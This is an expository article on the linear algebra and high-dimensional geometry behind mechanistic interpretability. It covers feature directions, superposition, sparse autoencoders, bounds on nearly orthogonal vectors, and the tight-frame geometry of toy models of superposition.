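# High-Dimensional Geometry, Sparse Coding and Linear Algebra in Interpretability Theory

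## Features as directions: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes, and how, from the numbers inside it. Some of these numbers are weights, which stay the same for every input. The others are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. A layer of width $d$ produces $d$ activations at a time, which together form an *activation vector*, a point in $d$-dimensional space. Much of the field's theory concerns the geometry of these points. Its central idea is that a network represents a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space. Researchers call such a property a *feature*.

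The mathematics behind this idea is mostly linear algebra, and two features in two dimensions are enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### The linear algebra, on one small matrix

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "about cats" and "happy in tone". The cat feature has the direction $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and the happy feature has the direction $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Side by side as columns, they make the matrix

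$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On a text where the cat feature has value 2 and the happy feature has value 1, the activation vector is $h = 2w_1 + 1w_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$.

The *inner product* of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0.6$. The *norm* of a vector is its length, the square root of its inner product with itself. Both feature directions have norm 1, and $h$ has norm $\sqrt{7.4}$, about 2.7. For vectors of norm 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so the angle between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is about 53 degrees. Vectors whose inner product is zero are at right angles, or *orthogonal*.

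The *projection* of $h$ onto the cat direction is $(2.6, 0)$, the point closest to $h$ on the line along that direction. Its length, 2.6, is the inner product $w_1 \cdot h$. But the cat feature has value 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the happy feature, whose direction partly points along the cat direction. This effect is called *interference*.

A *basis* is a set of directions whose weighted sums reach every point of the space in exactly one way. The two neuron axes form one basis, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ form another. A *change of basis* rewrites the same point in new coordinates: $h$ is $(2.6, 0.8)$ on the neuron axes and $(2, 1)$ in the feature basis. Multiplying by $W$ converts feature coordinates into neuron coordinates, and multiplying by the inverse matrix converts them back:

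$$W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. $W$ has rank 2. If both features shared the direction $(1, 0)$, the rank would drop to 1, $W$ would have no inverse, and the activation vector would depend only on the sum of the two feature values.

An *eigenvector* of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The Gram matrix $W^\top W$ lists the inner products between the feature directions, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it. Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) extends the idea to any matrix by finding orthogonal input directions, orthogonal output directions and the gains between them. For $W$, the input directions are again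 $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the output directions are roughly $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$, and the gains are $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.26$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. The first gain is twice the second, so the activation vector moves twice as far when both features rise by the same amount as when one rises and the other falls by that amount.

### A transformer layer as matrices

Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of width $d$, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it through one linear map and adds its result back through another. At any depth,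 the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Its width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The head computes the weights $A_{ij}$ by taking a score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ for each earlier position $j$, dividing it by the square root of the head's dimension, and applying the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one over $j$. So two matrix products describe the head. $W_Q^\top W_K$, the query-key or QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_O W_V$, the output-value or OV circuit, determines what it copies from them. Each product is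 a $d \times d$ matrix, but its rank can't exceed the head's dimension, often 64 or 128, because it maps through a space of that size.

The other component, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Ignoring constant terms, it adds $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} x)$ to the stream, where the *ReLU* replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Many models use a smoother function instead. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard reading of this formula as a memory, in which each neuron detects an input pattern in the stream and adds an output vector in proportion to the match. Before each component, a normalisation step rescales the stream vector. The older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which is a projection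 onto the space orthogonal to $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$.

Individual coordinates have a special status inside the MLP but not in the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, without changing the model's outputs. Doing the same inside the MLP would generally change the outputs, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of basis a *privileged basis* and uses the word "neuron" only for its coordinates.

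The residual stream also has too few dimensions for each MLP neuron to have its own. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

### The linear representation hypothesis

With $n$ features whose values on a given input are $f = (f_1, \ldots, f_n)$, the linear representation hypothesis reads

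$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \cdots + f_n w_n ,$$

where the $d \times n$ matrix $W$ has the feature directions as its columns. In trained networks the equality is at best approximate. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. *Linear representation* is the claim in the equation above, that the network adds features up as directions. *Linear accessibility* is the claim that the features can also be read off linearly, meaning that each has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $h$ is close to $f_i$. *Toy Models of Superposition* treated linear accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, since a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature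 that lies along a direction.

In the small example, whose *cat* and *happy* features come from Garg and colleagues, reading and writing use different vectors. The rows of $W^{-1}$ are the probes. The *cat* probe is $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$, and $b_1 \cdot h = 2.6 - 0.6 = 2$, the correct value for *cat*. The *happy* feature does not interfere because $b_1$ is orthogonal to its direction. One would add a multiple of $w_1$ to make a text more about cats, and take the inner product with $b_1$ to measure how much it is about cats. Overlapping directions do not harm linear reading as long as each probe is nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions.

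That exact fix needs an inverse, and a matrix with more columns than rows has none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single dimension with opposite signs, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The representation is perfectly linear, yet no linear probe explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second on every input except when both are active, and their accuracy approaches 100% as the features become rarer. So a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

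The angle between two feature directions depends on the choice of basis, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$ for some invertible matrix $A$, feature directions become $Aw$ and probes become $A^{-\top}b$. Every reading stays the same, but angles can change. The cat and happy directions are 53 degrees apart on the neuron axes, but in the feature basis they are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, at right angles. Whether two features overlap therefore depends on both their directions and the choice of inner product. Rotations preserve angles, so there is a decent case for the usual inner product in the residual stream, where normalisation uses ordinary length. The case is much weaker inside an attention head, where one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and transform the keys to compensate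 without changing the model's outputs. A cosine between two query vectors is therefore not a fact about what the model computes. Position encodings that act inside the head narrow this freedom but don't remove the problem.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, up from 5 at the end of 2022, and found that they don't all mean the same thing by it. The weak version of the hypothesis, that *some* features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, but the strong version, that *all* features a network uses are linear directions, has clear counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year, and moving the model's hidden state along such a circle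 changed its answers in predictable ways. These circles still count as "linear" if a feature can occupy a two-dimensional plane, but then a feature is no longer a single direction.

The answer also depends on what one counts as a feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether it concerns what one can decode from the activations or what the network goes on to use. This seems right, and it means that theorems starting from $h = Wf$ describe a trained network only as far as the equation fits that network's features.

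### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition to the definition, that some decoder must recover the value of every feature to within a stated error. This excludes networks whose feature directions overlap but which lose the information about the features.

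It is easy to confuse this with a different observation, that many neurons are *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated features. A rotation shows the difference. Start with two features on the neuron axes, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The first neuron's value becomes $0.71 f_1 - 0.71 f_2$ and the second's becomes $0.71 f_1 + 0.71 f_2$. Every neuron now responds to both features. Yet the inner product of the two directions is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so nothing overlaps, and rotating back returns both values exactly. The neurons are polysemantic because of the axes someone chose to look along. (In the residual stream such a rotation costs the model nothing. In front of a ReLU it would cost something, because the ReLU would cut off the negative values.)

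Superposition does imply polysemanticity. Each feature must move at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to respond to more than one feature. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, describes polysemanticity as something researchers observe and superposition as one explanation of it. Other possible explanations are that the features are orthogonal but don't align with the neuron axes, or that the network doesn't represent them linearly.

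If the features are orthogonal but rotated, interpreting the network means finding the right $d$ axes. If they are in superposition, no set of $d$ axes is enough. Changing the inner product doesn't help, because a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions under any inner product. Interpreting the network then requires a list of more than $d$ directions and an extra assumption to determine which of them are active on a given input. The usual assumption is sparsity, that only a few features, $k$ out of $n$, are active at once.

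### Sparse autoencoders, and how much theory they need

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to find such a list from activations alone. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a ReLU or a similar threshold, which gives a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each scaled by one of those numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active entries. The learned directions are called *latents*, to distinguish them from the features the network is thought to have. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, contains SAEs with between about 16,000 and a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at once. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because they need no labels, so nobody has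 to guess in advance which features exist. Researchers can then inspect each latent, describe it in words, trace its effects or edit it. However, a latent may not match a feature that the network actually uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and insists on separate evidence for recovering a feature, describing it, showing that the model computes with it, and getting practical use out of it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which accompanied the collection's release, says that the team had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

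Someone who downloads one of these SAEs can run it with two matrix multiplications and a threshold. Garg and colleagues needed much more mathematics to prove how much width linear reading requires. They used a bound on the rank of matrices close to the identity and a theorem from graph theory about networks without large cliques. But practitioners need some theory too. An SAE's encoder and decoder usually assign different vectors to the same latent, and users have wondered which is the "true" feature direction. The two vectors differ in the same way as $b_1$ and $w_1$ in the two-by-two example, and a practitioner who doesn't know this may steer with the wrong one. So it helps to ask, for each piece of mathematics that interpretability borrows, whether a theorist has to master it and whether a practitioner can safely take it as given.

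## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer in superposition must use directions that are only nearly orthogonal. The number that fit depends on how much overlap is allowed. Overlap is usually measured by the *coherence* $\mu$ of a set of unit vectors, which is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. With an allowed overlap of 0.1, two dimensions still have room for only two directions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more than $d$. The main example below uses $d = 4096$, the width of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models.

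### Random directions

Take any unit vector $u$. Build a second vector $v$ by flipping a fair coin for each coordinate and setting it to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, so that $v$ also has length 1. The inner product $u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i$ has mean zero because every $v_i$ does. The coin flips are independent, so the variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(u \cdot v) = \sum_i u_i^2 \cdot \frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{d}.$$

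The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it is the same if $v$ is a uniformly random point on the unit sphere. At $d = 4096$ it equals $1/64$, about 0.0156, so a typical pair of random directions is within a degree of a right angle.

An overlap of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded terms, limits how often that happens:

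$$P(|u \cdot v| \ge \mu) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

For $\mu = 0.1$ the right-hand side is about 2.6 in a billion. Now draw $n$ random vectors. They form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. This step is the *union bound*, and Garg and colleagues use it in the same way. The sum is less than $n^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Whenever that is at most 1, some draw has no bad pair, so a suitable set exists for every $n$ up to

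$$e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

With $d = 4096$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the exponent is 10.24, which gives about 28,000 vectors. Doubling the tolerated overlap to $\mu = 0.2$ quadruples the exponent to 40.96, which raises the count to its fourth power, about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

The figure of 28,000 is more than one random draw reliably delivers and less than the most that can fit. To be 99% sure that a single draw works, one can draw only 2,800 vectors, which is fewer than the 4,096 axes. Choosing the vectors one at a time allows far more. If $n$ good vectors are already in place, a new random one overlaps too much with at least one of them with probability at most $2n e^{-d\mu^2/2}$, so a vector that fits must exist as long as $n$ is below $\frac{1}{2}e^{d\mu^2/2}$. For an overlap of 0.1, this limit is about 390 million. Training doesn't place directions at random either, so the larger number is the better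 guide to what a layer could hold.

The number of vectors grows exponentially in $d$, but slowly at first. At an overlap of 0.1, the count from a single draw exceeds $d$ only above about 3,200 dimensions. At 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the formula gives only six vectors, even though the axes alone are 768 orthogonal vectors. At least one more fits, because the vector $(1, 1, 1, \ldots)/\sqrt{768}$ overlaps each axis by less than 0.04. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions*, ran simulations at such widths and estimated that between a thousand and a hundred thousand vectors can fit in 768 dimensions.

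### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Interpretability papers often credit these exponential counts to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about something more general. Take any $n$ points in a Euclidean space of any dimension, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $d > 8 \ln n / \varepsilon^2$, there is a linear map $L$ into $d$ dimensions such that every pair of points satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 \le \|Lx - Ly\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

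The condition does not depend on the original dimension. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten thousand images with a million pixels each can be mapped into about 7,400 dimensions, and ten million into about 12,900.

The lemma yields nearly orthogonal vectors when applied to the $n$ axis vectors of an $n$-dimensional space together with the origin. The map roughly preserves the lengths of the axis vectors and the distances between them, so they stay nearly orthogonal. Luisto calculates that their overlaps are at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. An overlap of 0.1 then requires $\varepsilon \approx 0.048$, and for $d = 4096$ the lemma guarantees only two vectors. Other published versions have constants of 16, 20 or 200 in place of the 8, which weakens the guarantee further. The guarantee is this weak because it covers every possible set of points, while the direct argument needs only one good set.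 The lemma is better cited for the logarithmic relationship between the dimension and the number of vectors than for an actual count.

The lemma's dimension bound is optimal, up to a constant factor, for preserving distances between points. Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that, for nearly the whole useful range of $\varepsilon$, some sets of $n$ points need on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions under any map, even a nonlinear one. They also conjectured the right order for all values of the parameters. Jain (2026) proved the remaining half of that conjecture in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*.

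### Spherical codes and Rankin's bounds

The arguments so far show that many directions fit, but proving an upper limit on their number is a different and older problem. A *spherical code* is a finite set of points on the unit sphere, and the spherical code problem is to place $n$ points so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Since $\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot y$ for unit vectors, this means making the largest inner product as small as possible.

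Mathematicians know exact solutions in only a few cases, and the obvious method for finding an upper limit can give a number that is far too high. This method draws a cap around each point, with an angular radius of half the required angle, and divides the sphere's area by the area of one cap. Luisto calculates that in 4,096 dimensions it allows about $10^{618}$ exactly orthogonal directions, although the true maximum is 4,096.

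Two bounds due to Rankin are sharp, and Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames*, give short proofs of both. The *simplex bound* comes from the fact that a squared length can't be negative:

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i w_i\Big\|^2 = n + \sum_{i \ne j} w_i \cdot w_j \le n + n(n-1)\max_{i \ne j} w_i \cdot w_j .$$

So the largest inner product is at least $-1/(n-1)$. Equality requires a regular simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron, and a simplex has at most $d+1$ corners.

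By the *orthoplex bound*, when $n \ge d+2$, the largest inner product between two different vectors is at least zero. With that many vectors, there are weights, some positive and some negative, that sum to zero and make the weighted sum of the vectors zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two separate groups of vectors, each with positive weights, that have the same sum. The inner product of those two sums is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It would be negative if every pair of vectors were at an obtuse angle, so at least one pair must have an inner product of zero or more. The $d$ axes and their opposites reach the bound with $2d$ vectors, and *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (2020) notes that no larger set does.

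Rankin's bounds treat opposite directions as perfectly separated. This suits a ReLU decoder, which can discard negative interference. But for a linear probe, an overlap of $-0.5$ causes as much interference as one of $+0.5$, so the absolute value of the overlap matters.

### The total-overlap bound and the Welch bound

Absolute overlaps obey a bound of their own, and it follows from the rank of the Gram matrix $G = W^\top W$. With $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, $G$ has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to $n$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $d$ numbers that sum to $n$ have squares that sum to at least $n^2/d$. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of $G$, and the diagonal contributes $n$ of that. What remains is the total squared overlap:

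$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{n^2}{d} - n = \frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

The sum has $n(n-1)$ terms, and the largest is at least the average. Dividing and taking the square root gives the *Welch bound*:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} .$$

For $d = 4096$ and $n = 65{,}536$, sixteen features per dimension, it comes to 0.0151. Random directions do almost as well on average and much worse at the extreme:

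| At $d = 4096$, $n = 65{,}536$ | Lower bound | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared overlaps of one feature with all others, summed (average) | 15 | 16 |
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.0151 | 0.0156 |
| Largest overlap | 0.0151 | about 0.1 |

The last entry comes from the union bound, which guarantees that a set exists with no overlap above 0.104. The largest overlap in a typical draw is about 0.097 under a normal approximation.

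Therefore, if a trained network's directions come close to the bound on average, that isn't evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, checked this for seven random matrices with the shapes of real SAE dictionaries. With the best linear probes for each matrix, the mean squared interference was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the lower bound. A low maximum overlap would be better evidence, because random directions don't have one. Only special arrangements reach the Welch bound exactly.

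The Welch bound follows from Rankin's simplex bound. Fickus and colleagues replace each vector $w$ with the matrix $ww^\top$, so that the inner product of two matrices is the squared overlap of their vectors. They then subtract the part that all these matrices share and apply the simplex bound. Applying the orthoplex bound in the same way also shows that more than $d(d+1)/2$ directions must have a coherence of at least $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Three-point bounds for energy minimization* (2011) points out that some arrangements attain this value.

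So $1/\sqrt{d}$ is a threshold, which is 0.0156 for $d = 4096$. Solving the Welch bound for $n$ shows that at most 6,936 directions can have a coherence of 0.01. At any coherence below the threshold, the number of directions is limited to about 8.4 million. Well above the threshold, the exponential constructions allow far more, such as the 390 million directions at a coherence of 0.1.

### When reading and writing directions differ

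These bounds apply to overlaps between feature directions, but a linear decoder can read feature $i$ with a separate probe $b_i$. The overlaps then form a matrix $B$ with entries $b_i \cdot w_j$, which needn't be symmetric but still has rank at most $d$. Borobia and colleagues show that the total-overlap bound and the Welch bound carry over unchanged if each probe is scaled so that $b_i \cdot w_i = 1$. Without this scaling, shrinking the probes would make the interference arbitrarily small, but it would also shrink the signal.

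The Welch bound has a weakness, though. As $n$ grows it levels off at $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it can't rule out $10^{1000}$ features at an overlap of 0.1. A theorem that Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves and applies to several fields does better. Let $B$ be an $n \times n$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, where $1/\sqrt{n} \le \varepsilon < 1/2$. Then its rank $d$ satisfies

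$$d \ge \frac{c \ln n}{\varepsilon^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

for some constant $c > 0$ that does not depend on $n$, $d$ or $\varepsilon$.

The eigenvalue argument above cannot by itself give a lower bound on the rank higher than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so Alon first raises every entry of $B$ to a power $k$. The ones on the diagonal don't change, and the other entries shrink to at most $\varepsilon^k$ in absolute value. If $B$ has rank $d$, the new rank is at most the number of ways to multiply together $k$ of its $d$ basis rows, with repeats allowed. Once $\varepsilon^k$ is below $1/\sqrt{n}$, the eigenvalue argument shows that the new rank is above $n/2$, which is possible only if $d$ is large. The full proof applies this to a suitably sized block of the matrix. If $B$ isn't symmetric, Alon averages it with its transpose, which at most doubles the rank.

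The theorem also implies that $n$ is at most exponential in $d\varepsilon^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Random vectors already achieve an exponential of $d\varepsilon^2/4$. Apart from constants, the exponents differ only by a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so even choosing the probes freely can't improve much on random directions.

With separate probes, features can be readable even when their directions are far from orthogonal and each probe is nearly orthogonal to its own feature's direction. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors $c_1, \ldots, c_n, a^*, b^*$ and set the feature directions to $w_i = c_i + 3a^*$ and the probes to $b_i = c_i + 3b^*$ (the 3 is one choice of many). Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction. But $b_i \cdot w_i$ is close to 1, and $b_i \cdot w_j$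 is at most 16 times the coherence of the starting vectors, so a wide enough layer can read every feature. They also prove that such cases cannot occur when all the feature and probe vectors have lengths close to 1.

### Many small overlaps add up

All of these results limit overlaps one pair at a time, but a probe picks up interference from every active feature at once. If $k$ features are active with values up to 1, the interference can reach $k\mu$. In the earlier example of 65,536 random directions, if 100 active features had overlaps of nearly 0.1 with the same sign, the interference would be close to ten times the signal. Even at the Welch bound, 100 overlaps of the same sign would add up to 1.5 times the signal.

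When the active features are chosen at random, their overlaps with an inactive feature have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The interference on that feature then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d} = 10/64$, about 0.16. With more than 65,000 inactive features, the highest reading among them will typically be about 0.65, when it should be 0. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a ReLU decoder that only has to identify the active features. When the directions are well spread, the decoder can handle on the order of $d/\ln n$ randomly chosen active features. For random directions, the paper's guarantee for every possible input reaches only the order of $\sqrt{d/\ln n}$. Real text falls somewhere between the random and worst cases, since its features don't occur independently.

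Good separation between pairs of directions doesn't ensure that different inputs give different activations, as Shi and colleagues stress. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by putting red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, as far apart as three directions can be. The three unit vectors sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the activation. A dark red (red at 1/3) and a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3) therefore land on the same point, and no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours are present at once, each point in the plane corresponds to a single colour.

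## Tight frames and polytopes in toy models of superposition

Ivanitskiy and colleagues set their three colour directions 120 degrees apart by hand. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already shown in 2022 that training can produce the same triangle in a network small enough to inspect completely. Much of the later theory of superposition starts from that network.

### The network and its loss

The network receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it into $d$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and tries to rebuild the list:

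$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The column $w_i$ does two jobs. It is the direction that writes feature $i$ into $h$, and it is also the probe that reads the feature back. The vector $b$ holds one adjustable constant, or bias, per feature. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

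$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 ,$$

where the *importance* $I_i$ stands in for how much a real network's task depends on feature $i$.

Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps only the $d$ most important features. Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU version with 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, this network also kept only the top five. As features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by placing less important features in *antipodal pairs*, where the two features point in opposite directions.

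To see why this works, suppose only feature $i$ is active, with value $t$, and $w_i$ has length 1. Output $i$ is then correct apart from the bias. Every other output $j$ should be zero, but it equals $\text{ReLU}(t\, w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)$. If the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative, the ReLU removes the error without needing a bias. If the overlap is small and positive, a slightly negative bias removes the error, but also lowers output $j$ when feature $j$ is active. Negative overlap causes error only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, whereas dropping a feature causes error whenever it is active, which happens with probability $p$. Sharing dimensions therefore becomes more favorable as features become rarer.

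The geometry depends on the loss penalizing nonzero outputs for inactive features. If the loss measured error only on the active feature, any set of unit vectors would give zero loss on these inputs, even $n$ copies of the same vector.

### The phase diagram

The smallest interesting case has two features in one dimension, with importances 1 and $I$. Elhage and colleagues varied $I$ from 0.1 to 10 and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01, trained ten networks at each setting, and compared the results with a calculation. The calculation is short if one leaves out the bias. Keeping only the first feature, $W = (1, 0)$, costs $Ip/3$, because a random value between 0 and 1 has a mean square of $1/3$. The antipodal pair $W = (1, -1)$ makes errors only when both features are active. Each output then falls short by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is $1/6$, so the cost is $(1+I)p^2/6$. For $I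 \le 1$, the pair is better when

$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I} .$$

A second feature with a tenth of the first one's importance is therefore worth representing only if the features are active less than 18% of the time. At this boundary the best second weight jumps from 0 to $-1$, and the trained networks showed a similarly sharp change. Elhage and colleagues call this a *phase change*. Their diagram has one region where the network represents only the first feature, one where it represents both in the same dimension, and one where it represents only the second.

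The best solution depends on which candidates are compared. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, that solves the bias-free case exactly and finds another region, the "confused feature" region. There the weights are close to $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and both outputs are the average of the two values. For equally important features, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than the antipodal pair's $p^2/3$ when $p > 4/7$.

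### Tight frames

With three features in two dimensions, the triangle becomes possible:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

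The first product is the *frame operator* $F = WW^\top$. When it is a multiple $A$ of the identity, the columns of $W$ form a *tight frame*, so they cover every direction equally. Any activation vector then satisfies $h = \frac{1}{A}\sum_i (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i$, much as it would with orthogonal axes. For unit vectors, $A = n/d$, which is $3/2$ here. Unit-norm tight frames are exactly the sets of unit vectors that reach the total-overlap bound from the previous section.

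The second product is the Gram matrix. Its off-diagonal entries all have the same absolute value, so the triangle is also an *equiangular tight frame*, which reaches the Welch bound. A regular pentagon is tight but not equiangular, since its overlaps are 0.31 between neighbours and $-0.81$ between non-neighbours.

The columns of the Gram matrix also give the network's outputs before the ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, these outputs are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the ReLU turns them into $(1, 0, 0)$. The triangle therefore stores three features in two dimensions with no error, as long as only one is active at a time.

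### Feature dimensionality and polytopes

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues compare its squared length with the total squared overlap along its direction. Write $u_i$ for $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The feature's *dimensionality* is then

$$D_i = \frac{w_i \cdot w_i}{\sum_j (u_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature orthogonal to all the others has $D_i = 1$, and a dropped feature has $D_i = 0$. For unit vectors, the denominator is the sum of the squares in one row of the Gram matrix:

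| Shape | $d$ | $n$ | Overlaps with the other vectors | Sum of squares, including 1 for itself | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | $-1$ | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | $-1/2$ (twice) | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | $-1/3$ (three times) | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 0.31 (twice), $-0.81$ (twice) | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 1/3 (twice), $-1/3$, 0.14 (twice), $-0.80$ (twice) | 8/3 | 3/8 |

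All five are tight frames, so $D_i$ is simply $d/n$. The square antiprism here is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. (The version with equal edges is a little flatter, isn't quite tight, and gives 0.37.)

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and plotted each feature's dimensionality as they varied the sparsity. The values clustered at exactly the five fractions in the table, and at 0 for dropped features. The value 1/2 persisted over a wide range of sparsities. Rankin's orthoplex bound may explain this, because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can have no positive overlap, and antipodal pairs reach that maximum.

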